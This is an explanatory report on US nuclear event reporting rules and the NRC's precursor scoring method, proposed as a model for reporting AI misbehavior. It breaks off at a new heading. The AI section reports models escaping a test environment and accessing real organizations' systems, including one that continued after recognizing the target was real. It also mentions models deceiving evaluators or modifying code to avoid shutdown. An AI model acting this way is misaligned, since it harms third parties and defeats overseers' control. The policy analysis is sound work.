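# Nuclear event reporting and precursor analysis as models for reporting AI misbehavior

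## Why an event that harmed nobody can be worth reporting

Companies that run nuclear power plants in the United States must report certain faults, such as a seriously weakened safety barrier, even when nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped. They file licensee event reports with the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Analysts in the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) program search those reports for events that could have led to reactor core damage and calculate how close the plant came to it. The NRC set up the program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, according to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*.

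Lawmakers have begun to impose reporting duties on companies that build advanced AI systems, as in California's Senate Bill 53, and nuclear event reporting is an obvious model. How much of it they can borrow depends on its details, starting with the accident it is meant to prevent.

### Core damage and the barriers around it

The uranium fuel in a power reactor keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so water has to keep cooling it. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk* describes several different cooling systems at each plant, most of them running on electricity, with emergency diesel generators in case the main power source fails. If cooling fails for long enough, the water level drops, and the uncovered fuel heats up and begins to break down. Engineers call this core damage. The NRC's 2013 glossary of risk terms defines it as damage sufficient to allow a release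 of radioactive material from the core that could affect public health. Core melt comes later, if operators cannot restore cooling. A reactor can have core damage without radiation reaching anybody.

Radioactive material from the fuel has to get past three barriers to escape a nuclear plant. The first is the cladding, the sealed metal tubes that hold the fuel pellets. The second is the boundary of the cooling system, which consists of a steel reactor vessel, nine inches to a foot thick, and the pipes that carry water to and from it. The third is the containment, a building of reinforced concrete and steel around the whole reactor, with walls up to several feet thick. Core damage breaches the first barrier, so only the other two remain to contain the material.

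Core damage is also a convenient endpoint for risk calculations. In probabilistic risk assessment, the standard method of estimating how likely an accident is, analysts list the disturbances that could start one, work out which combinations of failures would then lead to a bad outcome, and add up the probabilities. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains that estimates of core damage have relatively small uncertainties because engineers understand a reactor's protective systems well. Estimates of how much radioactive material would then escape are less precise, and estimates of the health effects are the least precise because they depend on things like wind direction.

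The general approach to containing radioactive material is defense in depth. The NRC's *Defense in depth* says the key is to create several independent and redundant layers, so that the plant never relies on one layer alone, however robust. The layers include the three barriers, access controls, safety systems and emergency measures. Redundancy means having more than one component for the same function, such as several pumps instead of one (NRC, 2016).

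When layers of protection back each other up, the loss of one usually has no visible effect. The plant still makes electricity and the public is still unharmed, so someone has to look for the failure to find it.

### Four things a report can be about

A report to a regulator can be about harm, an initiating event, a degraded barrier or a deviation from procedure. These are easy to confuse, and if a reporting rule doesn't distinguish between them, the regulator will receive the wrong reports.

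Harm includes injuries, radiation doses and contaminated land. An initiating event is a disturbance that starts a possible accident sequence, such as a broken cooling pipe or the loss of electricity from the grid, which the safeguards may or may not stop. A degraded barrier is a standing condition in which a barrier is still in place but can do less than the plant's safety case (the documented argument that the plant is safe) assumes. For example, a containment building with a leaking seal is degraded even if the reactor is running normally and nothing has happened to reveal the leak. A deviation is a departure from the license or from a written procedure. NRC licenses set limits and conditions on equipment, operating procedures, testing and maintenance, so a crew that skips a required test of a diesel generator has deviated.

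A deviation from procedure and a loss of protection can each occur without the other. A generator that the crew failed to test may still work perfectly, and a pipe may crack even though everyone followed every procedure. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, agency staff run their own analysis of a potential precursor, such as the cracked pipe, when the inspection process did not evaluate it, for instance because inspectors found no deficiency in the operator's performance. The program sorts events into two types, neither of which requires harm: a degraded condition with no initiating event, and an initiating event with or without failed equipment. A degraded condition can affect the three barriers or the pumps, generators and other equipment that protect them.

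The NRC calls an event of either type a precursor if it scores high enough. Other writers use the word more loosely. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) defines a precursor as any situation that would have led to a serious event if a small set of behaviors or conditions had been slightly different.

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) gives several reasons to collect reports of near misses. Near misses happen much more often than accidents, so they supply data where accident statistics are thin or do not exist. They can reveal a way of failing that nobody had put in the risk model. They also keep people alert in organizations where accidents are rare. The report lists the Concorde crash, the Paddington train crash in London and an explosion at a Morton Salt chemical plant as disasters that followed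 near misses. Because these cases were chosen after the disasters, they cannot show how often a similar warning is not followed by an accident, and the report itself cautions that accidents look more predictable in hindsight than they were.

A stronger argument comes from arithmetic, and it needs no disasters at all.

### The arithmetic of a missing barrier

Suppose that an accident requires three barriers to fail on the same occasion. Engineers call an occasion on which a barrier has to work a demand. Suppose further that each barrier fails once in 100 demands, and that the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of the others no more likely. (The figures are round numbers for illustration, not reactor data.) The chance of an accident on any one demand is then

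1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Now one barrier disappears and nobody notices. It fails on every demand, so its factor becomes 1:

1 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

With one of the three barriers missing, the risk of an accident is a hundred times higher, but the count of harms is still zero and will probably stay there for a long time. An accident would become more likely than not only after roughly 6,900 demands. Over the next 1,000 demands, the chance of no accident is about 90 percent with two barriers and 99.9 percent with three, so the regulator can learn almost nothing from a clean record over that period about whether a barrier is missing. A single test of the missing barrier would nearly settle the question, because it is certain to fail, while a sound barrier would fail only one time in 100.

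All of this assumes that the barriers are independent, and real barriers seldom are fully independent. Two or more safeguards can fail for one shared reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The NRC glossary gives the example of bad fuel oil that stops two emergency diesel generators from starting. Another of its examples is emergency cooling pumps that run on electricity. If offsite power is lost and the diesel generators fail, the pumps stop too, even if nothing is wrong with them.

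If a shared cause defeats all three barriers once in 1,000 demands, the chance of an accident is about one in 1,000 from the start. That is a thousand times the figure obtained by multiplying the barriers' separate failure rates. The undetected loss of one barrier then raises the chance by only about a tenth, so it is a mistake to score that loss as a hundredfold increase, and the shared cause is the thing most worth reporting.

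Reports of harmless events can help reveal errors in a risk model. The National Academy of Engineering committee pointed out that a model may wrongly treat two failures as independent, and that if they are linked, they will appear together in the reports more often than the model predicts. Analysts can use the reports to correct the model, provided that somebody collected them before an accident happened.

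### AI misbehavior and loss of control

AI misbehavior is conduct by an AI system that its developer did not intend and that works against the system's instructions or oversight, whether or not it causes harm. Such conduct might lead to loss of control, an accident that leaves people unable to reliably correct, contain or shut down an AI system.

A 2026 case shows how the nuclear distinctions apply to AI. On July 21 the AI developer OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic, a rival developer, responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its Claude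 models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Each test required the model to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the test environment, and neither company knew about the connection.

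The open connection was the missing barrier. In two of the three incidents, a model then had trouble reaching its fictional target and looked elsewhere, which is roughly comparable to an initiating event. The harm in the most serious incident was that models extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic mentions no broken procedure in its account, so there may have been no deviation. There was no loss of control either, since Anthropic could stop its tests and did so on the day it found the first suspicious records. Whether the incidents were misbehavior is also debatable. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, although one model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized in its written reasoning that the system it was attacking was real and continued anyway.

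The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organizations it had reached by the time it published its account had noticed nothing. A rule triggered by harm would therefore have produced a report about three months late, in a case where the damage was limited and people were still in charge. A rule triggered by the open connection could have produced a report before any model used it, but only if somebody had checked. Anthropic admits that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand would have helped. A reporting duty is of little use for conditions that nobody looks for, which is one reason the testing requirements in a nuclear license matter as much as the duty to report.

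A late report of a loss of control may be useless, because people may no longer be able to regain control. Definitions differ on whether loss of control includes this difficulty. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adds that there is no clear path to regaining control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents both definitions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organization Apollo Research, surveyed the literature and found no agreed definition. They proposed a scale that runs from events that people can contain fairly easily, through very damaging events that they can contain with great difficulty, to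 permanent ones such as human extinction.

The usefulness of a harm-based rule depends on where an accident lies on that scale. People can read the report of a recoverable accident and build better barriers, but after a permanent one it is too late, and the rule will have helped only if smaller harms happened to come first. They might, but the three-barrier calculation shows that protection can decline without causing any harm.

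There already seem to be AI events to report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) describes models in research settings that deceive evaluators or modify code to avoid shutdown, and says that people often dismiss similar behavior in commercial systems as glitches. It is much harder to tell how much any one of these episodes adds to the risk of losing control, and requiring a report of every glitch would have drawbacks. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that too low a threshold can swamp a reporting system with false alarms and persuade people that it has little value, while too high or too precise a threshold can miss dangerous events that nobody anticipated. It added that a precise definition may be impossible for new technologies, or for systems without a quantitative risk analysis. AI is a new technology, and its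 developers have no accepted equivalent of core damage whose probability they could calculate.

The NRC started from a better position. Sattison notes that when it set up the ASP program, the law already required plants to report operational events, and the first full risk study of commercial reactors was four years old. The question for AI is therefore which parts of the nuclear system carry over and what people would have to build first: a description of the barriers exact enough to tell when one is degraded, a model of how an accident would unfold, a way to score an event against that model, and a body with the power to check the reports and act on them.

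## Deciding what to report: the NRC rule on degraded safety barriers

US nuclear plants report to the NRC under two rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72) requires telephone calls within hours. *Licensee event report system* (10 CFR 50.73) requires written licensee event reports (LERs) within 60 days. Most of the events and conditions these rules list involve no harm to anyone.

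Both rules leave some of their most important words undefined, such as "seriously". To interpret them, plants use the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (2013), usually called NUREG-1022. In September 2024 the agency replaced the document's section on degraded barriers with Supplement 2. The guidance is not legally binding, but NRC staff accept following it as a way to comply with the rules.

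When somebody at the plant finds a problem, the staff work out whether it meets one of the reporting criteria. If it does, they phone the NRC, write a report, or do both. Occasionally they withdraw the report later.

### Discovery

Unlike an emergency shutdown, a degraded barrier often isn't obvious when it happens, so the plant needs to know when the 60-day reporting period starts. Under the 2013 guidelines, it generally starts when someone first sees the problem. If a technician notices a fault and an engineer reviews it a few days later, the 60 days run from the technician's observation. When staff needed an analysis to tell whether a condition was reportable, the NRC expected them to work at a pace that matched the possible danger and to report once they had significant doubts about the equipment.

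Supplement 2 changed this for degraded barriers and unanalyzed conditions. If the staff cannot readily tell whether such a condition is serious, "discovery" now means the moment they complete the evaluation showing that it is. The NRC reasoned that an earlier start could lead plants to make more calls that they later retract, which wastes both sides' time. But the agency may hear nothing about a suspected serious fault while the plant is still studying it. Supplement 2 sets no time limit for the study and says only that its pace should fit the potential safety significance. The new section also omits the 2013 section's policy that a plant in doubt should report.

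The two documents treat one case differently. A plant had shut down and was checking its fuel for leaks by sipping, a method that detects radioactive material escaping through the cladding. The results showed four confirmed leaks and 12 possible ones, and the plant phoned the NRC because the damage looked widespread. More tests showed that the 12 were false alarms, caused by radioactive material trapped in deposits on the fuel, so the plant retracted its report. The NRC presented this as a proper retraction in 2013, but in 2024 it used the case as an example of a plant that did not yet need to call.

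The NRC requires plants to report a reportable problem even if employees have already discussed it with the resident inspector or the NRC found it, though some plant employees have believed otherwise. The NRC also treats a discrepancy that engineers find while reviewing old design documents like any other reportable item.

A condition that has ended by the time somebody discovers it can still be reportable, because both rules cover the three years before discovery. When the NRC introduced this limit in 2000, most of the companies that commented wanted two years, which covers one refueling cycle. The agency explained in *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) that it tracks plant performance over three years and needed the reports to cover the same period.

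### When a barrier is "seriously" degraded

The central criterion appears in both rules in almost the same words. A plant must report any event or condition that results in the plant, "including its principal safety barriers, being seriously degraded". The principal barriers are the cladding, the coolant boundary and the containment. A plant must also report being in an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety.

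During the revision that ended in 2000, one commenter complained that the rule did not define "seriously degraded". Another wanted a rule that people could apply without a guidance document of more than 100 pages. The NRC rejected both comments, replying that no rule can be worded precisely enough to cover every situation and that very similar guidance had defined the phrase since 1983.

That guidance consists mostly of examples, and nearly all of them refer to a number or standard set before the fault occurred. For cladding, the standard is the number of failures the plant expected. At one reactor, measurements of the cooling water suggested that 6 to 12 fuel rods had failed. After the plant shut down, radioactive iodine in the water rose from an average of 0.025 microcuries per milliliter to 11.45. Inspections then found holes in about 300 rods, spread over 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies.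 Most of the holes were pinhole-sized, and metal debris from an earlier repair had worn them into the cladding. The NRC classes this as reportable because the failures were widespread and well above the expected number. A plant does not have to report cladding failures under this criterion if their number was expected and their cause was ordinary.

The standard for the metal of the coolant boundary is the boiler and pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). A weld flaw that fails the code's acceptance standards is reportable. Steam generator tubes, the thin tubes in which reactor water gives up its heat to a separate water supply, have their own limits in each plant's license. Even if a worn tube needs repair and hasn't been repaired, the tubes are not seriously degraded if they meet the license's limits on structural strength and on leakage during an accident.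 Unusual stress on a barrier, such as a pressure surge that exceeds the limit for a cold reactor vessel, can also count, even if there is no visible damage.

A plant must report a total containment leak rate above the limit in its license. It measures the rate before anyone repairs the valves. Many pipes through the containment wall have one valve on the inside and one on the outside. For these pipes, the NRC has plants count only the smaller of the two leak rates, since the tighter valve limits what can escape. A valve that leaks badly therefore adds little to the total if the other closes properly.

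An unanalyzed condition is a state of the plant that its safety analysis does not cover. In 1983 the Commission explained that when pieces of safety equipment were out of service at the same time, it wanted a report only if the pieces were functionally related or if plant safety was significantly compromised. Without that limit, the term could cover a great deal, including one piece being out for maintenance while an unrelated piece was out because of a minor fault, if nobody had analyzed that combination.

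Safety systems often have two or more trains, which are separate sets of equipment that can each do the job. Missing fire barriers are reportable if one fire could disable all the trains that can shut the reactor down. Missing protective wrap on one train is not reportable if another train is in a different fire area with the required separation. A commenter objected in 1999 that the reportable example treated a missing fire barrier as seriously as a damaged containment. The NRC kept the example because risk studies continued to show that fire was one of the main contributors to reactor risk.

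### Two other triggers that require no harm

Every plant's license also includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that has to work, how long each item may be out of service and how often the staff must test it. If a standby pump breaks, for instance, the plant might have seven days to fix it and then a few more hours to shut down. If a condition lasts longer than the two periods combined, the plant has operated in a way that the specifications prohibit and must file an LER, even if the staff didn't know about the condition and corrected it as soon as they found it. The plant doesn't have to telephone the NRC unless the condition also meets another criterion.

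In an example from the NRC, a plant may operate without a certain standby component for seven days, after which it has eight hours to shut down. A routine test, done on schedule every 30 days, shows that the component does not work. The plant then learns from its records that mechanics assembled the component wrongly 30 days earlier. Thirty days is longer than the seven days and eight hours allowed, so the plant has to report the fault.

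Without those records, there would have been no report. If a test is on time, the plant assumes the equipment failed at the moment of the test, unless there is firm evidence that it failed earlier. If the test is late, the plant assumes the equipment failed on the day the test was due. The NRC uses these assumptions to keep routine test failures out of the reporting system. But a fault that lasted for most of a test interval can also go unreported if it left no evidence of when it began.

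The other trigger is a condition that could have prevented a system from performing a safety function. The four safety functions in the rules are shutting down the reactor and keeping it shut down, removing residual heat, controlling the release of radioactive material, and limiting the consequences of an accident. In 1999 the industry asked the NRC to replace "could have prevented" with "is preventing". The NRC refused, because the test is whether the system would have worked if needed. At one plant, an inspection found damaged bearings on both emergency diesel generators. Both had been running before the inspection, but the condition was reportable because there was reasonable doubt that they could run for as long as an accident might require.

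The plant applies this test one system at a time. A broken pump is not reportable if another pump in the same system could have done the job, but the loss of a whole system is reportable even if a different system could have taken over. Companies objected to applying this rule to high-pressure coolant injection, an emergency cooling system in boiling water reactors that has only one train. They pointed out that other systems back it up and that the standard specifications let a plant run for 14 days without it. The NRC answered that the criterion was meant to capture the failure of a system, and that the agency's own performance indicators counted such failures.

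### What the plant is supposed to be

All of these triggers depend on documents that describe the plant as it should be, including the license, the ASME code, the safety analysis, the forecast of fuel failures and the maintenance program. An engineer who finds a flaw in a weld does not have to decide how dangerous such flaws are in general, because the code already sets a limit. Applying phrases like "reasonable doubt" still takes judgment. The NRC accepts the judgment of one technically qualified person in simple cases, and suggests recording who made it, when and on what basis.

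This dependence on documents exempts some violations and failures from reporting. If the NRC relaxes a technical specification before anyone discovers that the plant violated the old version, the plant does not have to report the violation. The rule on failures with a single cause, which the NRC added in 2000, does not apply to a shared weakness that is an expected consequence of the approved design. For example, if the approved design connects two safety systems to the same power supply, the failure of that supply is not reportable under this rule. The reports therefore reveal departures from what the NRC approved better than they reveal hazards in the approved design.

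A more general rule, 10 CFR 50.9, covers part of this gap. It requires a plant to notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information that has significant implications for public health and safety and that no other rule requires it to report. A plant cannot avoid this duty by never "finding" anything significant, because the NRC can cite the effort the plant put into evaluating the information as evidence that the plant thought it important.

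The same approach carries over to plants licensed under Part 53, a new set of regulations. Part 53 took effect on April 29, 2026, according to the NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations in 2026*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* for these plants keeps the phrase about seriously degraded principal safety barriers. The older rule names the four safety functions and lists particular cooling and power systems, while the new one refers to the functions and equipment identified for each plant under other sections of Part 53. The new rule also replaces the "unanalyzed" condition with one that the plant did not cover in a specific analysis, which the rule cites by section number. The reporting rule therefore relies on each plant's own safety documents to describe the reactor adequately.

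### The proposal to report single components

Until January 2001, plants also had to report any condition outside their design basis, the requirements and assumptions behind the design. The NRC wanted to drop this criterion because it produced reports of design and analysis defects that had little effect on safety. It still wanted reports of defects that might affect more than one piece of equipment, so in July 1999 it proposed that plants report a single component if its ability to perform its safety function was significantly degraded and the same condition could reasonably be expected to affect similar components in the plant.

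The NRC received 27 comment letters on its proposals, from 24 companies that ran nuclear plants, two organizations of such companies and one state agency. Most of the commenters strongly objected to the component criterion. They argued that the other criteria would already catch anything significant, and that "significantly degraded" and "reasonably be expected" were too vague to apply consistently. They also warned that plant staff would have to screen every failure of a single component and would file many reports about events that hardly mattered.

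In its final rule, the NRC said it had kept the criterion but modified it. The change removed the criterion's main idea, that a degraded component was enough to require a report. A plant now has to report a single cause only if it could have prevented a safety function in two or more trains or channels in different systems. Normal and expected wear does not count. The NRC estimated that the new criterion would produce fewer reports than the old design-basis criterion.

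The agency's own example shows the effect of the change. A plant found a crack running 75 percent of the way through the stem of a valve. The cause was an unsuitable material, which workers had also used in a similar valve in another system. Under the 1999 proposal, the first valve would probably have been enough for a report, since it was badly degraded and there was good reason to suspect the other. Under the final rule, the answer depends on whether the second valve was also significantly degraded, or would have become so before routine maintenance caught it. (The first valve could still lead to an LER under the technical specifications if it had put its train out of action for too long.)

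The companies' objection about workload was reasonable, since a plant has thousands of components and some are always failing. But the proposal would have given the NRC earlier warning of the shared defects that lead to common-cause failures.

### The call and the written report

The criterion the staff choose determines the reporting deadline. The table lists the main triggers under the rule in force in July 2026.

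| Deadline | Main triggers |
|---|---|
| Call within 1 hour | Declaration of an emergency; a departure from the technical specifications to protect people in an emergency |
| Call within 4 hours | Start of a shutdown that the specifications require; an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor; an event in which emergency cooling water enters the coolant system, or should have; a safety or environmental matter that leads to a news release or a notice to another agency |
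| Call within 8 hours | A seriously degraded barrier; an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety; a condition that, at the time of discovery, could have prevented a safety function; a major loss of the ability to assess an emergency or communicate offsite |
| LER within 60 days of discovery | Most of the non-emergency conditions above; operation that the specifications prohibit; a single cause that disables several trains |

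These deadlines may not last. Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue the final rules within 18 months. According to Power Magazine, a rule proposed on July 1, 2026 would make changes across Part 50, which contains both reporting rules.

The reporting deadlines reflect how soon the NRC might have to act. In 2000 the NRC reserved the one-hour deadline for events that might need immediate action to protect the public. The four-hour deadline was for events where it might want to activate part of its response plan or answer public concern. The eight-hour deadline was for conditions that might need action within about a day, such as a special inspection, and it covered degraded barriers. Previously, plants had one hour to report a degraded barrier found while the reactor was running and four hours to report one found while it was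 shut down.

The industry favored a simpler scheme with no four-hour category. North Carolina opposed it because state officials advise on public health during an incident and have difficulty getting information from a plant unless a federal rule sets a prompt deadline. The NRC kept the four-hour limit for events that involve a news release or another agency.

If the event is still going on after the call, the plant's staff must immediately report any worsening of conditions, the results of their evaluations and any plant behavior they do not understand. They must also keep the line open if the NRC asks.

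The Code of Federal Regulations requires the written report to be detailed enough for a reader who knows nuclear plants in general, but not this one, to understand the whole event. The report must describe the state of the plant beforehand, the equipment that was already out of service, when things happened, and the cause of each failure and how it was discovered. It must also give the manufacturer and model of each failed component, which helps other plants that use the same part. Finally, it must list corrective actions, earlier similar events at the plant, and a person the NRC can call with questions.

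The plant must also report which other equipment could have done the job of whatever failed, because this information is necessary for the ASP program's calculations. In 1999 the NRC proposed that plants also list the systems they could have used if something else had failed as well. Most commenters objected, some arguing that the possible combinations of failures are endless. The NRC dropped the idea for running reactors because it could usually get missing details by phone. It did require extra information about reactors that were shut down, since analysts cannot assume that their standby equipment is available.

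Plants used to have 30 days to submit the written report. The NRC extended this to 60 days so that more of them could finish investigating the cause first and would not have to send a corrected version later. It made clear that the extension did not give plants more time for repairs.

### Three decisions

In one reportable case, a plant was in hot shutdown when its staff found leaks at six of the flanges, or bolted joints, that connect the control rod drives to the reactor vessel. When they took one apart, they found that about half of one section of its nut ring had corroded away. Two of the four bolt holes in that section no longer gripped their bolts. The leaks came from gaskets that had slowly deteriorated with age. The joint was a seriously degraded barrier, even though the reactor was shut down, because it is part of the coolant boundary and the damage to its metal was more than the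 ASME code accepts. Under the current rules, the plant would have eight hours to call the NRC and 60 days to file an LER.

After a ten-month refueling outage, another plant realized that it had skipped monthly tests that its technical specifications required even during shutdown. The staff ran the tests immediately. If the equipment passes, the plant doesn't have to file an LER, even though it repeatedly violated its specifications. The NRC stopped requiring reports of such cases in 2000 because they had not proved significant, since the equipment had worked all along. If the equipment fails and has been inoperable for longer than the specifications allow, the plant must file an LER.

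**Reported and then retracted.** *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a case at Dresden 2, a boiling water reactor in Illinois. On November 20, 2023, a monthly ultrasonic examination revealed a pocket of air in the discharge piping of the high-pressure coolant injection system. Air in the pipe can put heavy loads on it when the pump starts. The staff declared the system inoperable, let the air out and returned the system to service about 38 minutes after the discovery. Because the system has only one train, its loss meets the criterion for a condition that could have prevented a safety function. The plant's LER is dated January 19, 2024, 60 days after the discovery.

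A contractor for the plant then calculated that the system would have worked despite the air and that pipe loads would have stayed within design limits. By late May the plant had retracted the LER. The ASP analyst agreed that the safety function had not been lost and closed the case on May 23. The retraction seems reasonable, although it relied on the contractor's evaluation, and no NRC inspection report had discussed the condition by then.

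The NRC asks for a sound, logical basis whenever a plant withdraws a report. If the plant first declared equipment inoperable and later reversed that decision, it should explain why. The NRC keeps a retracted telephone report in its database together with the retraction, but it deletes a canceled LER from the LER database. Someone who searched that database to learn how often air collects in these pipes would miss the Dresden case, though the appendix to Hunter's report includes a short account of it.

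## Scoring a harmless event: how the Accident Sequence Precursor program calculates

Analysts in the ASP program score an event by entering it into a mathematical model of the plant. The model produces a probability, so they can compare a broken pump at one plant with a power failure at another.

### How the program began

In 1975 the NRC completed the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full risk assessment of commercial reactors. An independent group, usually called the Lewis Committee, reviewed the study for the agency. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the committee recommended in 1978 that the NRC use more operating data and put possible precursors through the same kind of analysis, with peer review. The ASP program started the following summer. A special inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident later made a similar recommendation,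 that both the industry and the NRC evaluate operating experience systematically.

The program's first report, published in June 1982, covered 1969 to 1979. Sattison writes that the analysts examined about 19,400 LERs and identified 169 precursors. They used one set of generic models for pressurized water reactors and another for boiling water reactors, the two types in commercial use in the United States. Each set covered only four ways for an accident to start: a loss of the main water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, a loss of offsite power, a small leak of coolant, and a broken steam line.

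These models were good enough to estimate risk across the industry, but they ignored most of the differences between plants. In the mid-1980s the analysts began sorting plants into classes with similar designs. For the events of 1994 they switched to 75 plant-specific models covering more than 100 reactors. Sattison notes that a very specific model has too little operating data behind it, while a very generic one limits what analysts can learn from the data.

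### From report to analysis

Staff at the Idaho National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, read the LERs first. They compare each report with a list of criteria and drop it if it meets none of them. The NRC's current list covers:

- an unplanned emergency shutdown with complications, such as two or more control rods that fail to insert
- a shutdown that involves a recognized starting point for core damage, such as a loss of offsite power or a coolant leak
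- the loss of at least one train of an important safety system, such as emergency power or emergency cooling
- an event that the company's own risk assessment scores at one in a million or higher
- any other event that, in the reader's experience, could have led to core damage

About 85 percent of LERs drop out at this stage. In the 1970s and 1980s, the readers usually dropped a failure if the plant still had a working backup. Later experience showed that losing a single train can be enough to make an event a precursor, so the NRC thinks it probably undercounted precursors in those decades. This is one reason the criteria have changed over the years.

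An ASP analyst reviews the remaining reports and can often dismiss one without a detailed analysis. If a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions puts the score below the threshold, a more careful calculation won't change the answer. The analyst can also dismiss a report because the equipment would still have worked, as with the air pocket at Dresden, or because the equipment was out of action for less time than the license allows.

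The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) includes a typical example of a dismissed event. In December 2023, electronic noise from a failed circuit card closed a steam valve at Hatch 2, a boiling water reactor, and disabled the high-pressure coolant injection system for about four hours. The license allowed the system to be out of service for up to 14 days. The analyst looked for other equipment that had been out of service at the same time, found none, and closed the case without calculating a score.

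An analyst examines the cases that remain after this review in detail, using a standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) model, the NRC's computer model of the risks at a particular plant. The analyst compares the event with the model and adds anything relevant that the model lacks. The first estimate assumes that the plant's crew does not recover from the failures. The analyst then considers what the crew could have done and recalculates.

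A second analyst and the branch chief check every evaluation, including the simple ones. Since 2024 the NRC has also given the company that runs the plant 30 days to review each precursor analysis. Before that, it sent companies only analyses that scored 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) or higher. Companies have access to the SPAR models of their own plants, so they can rerun the calculation and challenge its assumptions.

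For 1990, Sattison counts 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that were not scored because they were impractical to analyze or had too little information. The number of unscored events had fallen to zero by 1997. Nuclear risk assessment was already 15 years old in 1990, so a new program for AI will probably leave many events unscored at first.

### When something has started an accident sequence

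A SPAR model contains event trees. Each tree starts with an initiating event and branches at every safeguard that might stop an accident, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree leads to an end state, such as a safely cooled core or core damage. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of the events along it. Many of the branches are backed by a fault tree, a second diagram that shows how the safeguard could fail, for example because a valve sticks or a pump has no power.

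If an initiating event occurred, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), following the NRC's handbook for these analyses, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). The analyst sets the probability of the observed initiating event to 1 and the probabilities of all other initiating events to 0, then marks the equipment that failed as failed. The CCDP is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that still lead to core damage.

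This simplified example uses invented figures. A plant loses offsite power, and diesel generator A fails to start. Generator B starts, and the crew keeps the core cool until power returns. To score the event, the analyst considers what would have happened if B had failed too. A steam-driven pump could have cooled the core without the generators, but only until its control batteries ran down. If the pump had also failed, the crew would have had about an hour to restore power.

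Suppose that generator B fails 2 times in 100 and so does the pump. The crew fails to restore power before the batteries run down 1 time in 100, and fails to restore it within an hour half the time. The event tree then has five paths:

| Generator B | Steam-driven pump | Power restored in time | End state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Core cooled | 0.98 |
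| Fails | Works | Yes | Core cooled | 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.019404 |
| Fails | Works | No | Core damage | 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.000196 |
| Fails | Fails | Yes | Core cooled | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Fails | Fails | No | Core damage | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0002 |

The probabilities of the two paths to core damage add up to 0.000396, so the CCDP is about 4×10⁻⁴, or 4 in 10,000. If generator A had not failed, the analyst would also have multiplied by the probability of it failing. If that probability were 1 in 100, the CCDP would have been about 4×10⁻⁶, a hundredth as large.

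In the example, generator B did start, but the analyst still gives it a 2 percent chance of failing. The NRC calls this the "failure memory approach". Analysts treat the failures that happened as certain but assume that what worked could have failed. If they treated the successes as certain too, every event without core damage would score zero. The CCDP therefore estimates how often core damage would follow if the same event happened many times with the same equipment broken.

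Not every fault counts as a failure in the model. A plant violates its license if a pump delivers 500 gallons a minute when the license requires 600, but the pump has not failed if 500 gallons would be enough to prevent core damage. A diesel generator that takes 20 seconds to pick up its electrical load instead of the required 10 may also be reportable without affecting the score. If a fault makes failure more likely but not certain, the analyst can raise the component's failure probability. When analysts have too little information to judge how bad a fault was, they tend to assume that the component failed completely.

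### What the crew could have done

Plant crews can often work around a failure, which can lower the score considerably. The NRC handbook distinguishes recovery, which means restoring a lost function some other way, from repair, which means fixing the broken part. For example, a crew can recover a function by starting a system manually when the automatic signal fails, or by opening a valve with a hand wheel when its motor fails.

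Analysts can take a recovery action into account if it was plausible and feasible in the circumstances. They consider whether the crew had a procedure, training, enough people and some indication that action was needed. They take repairs into account less often, because core damage would usually happen before the crew could finish, and spare parts may not be available. Diesel generators and offsite power are exceptions, because the industry has records of how long it takes to restore them.

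In the example above, suppose that generator A failed only because it never received the signal to start, and that the crew would fail to start it manually one time in ten. The CCDP would drop from about 4×10⁻⁴ to about 4×10⁻⁵. A tenfold error in the crew's estimated failure probability would cause a tenfold error in the CCDP.

The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* lists seven precursors from fiscal years 2010 to 2012 that scored at least 10⁻⁴. Five involved an emergency shutdown of the reactor, and in four of those the crew had recovered from the failures. All four scored that high even after the analysts reduced their scores to account for the recovery actions.

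### When nothing has happened yet

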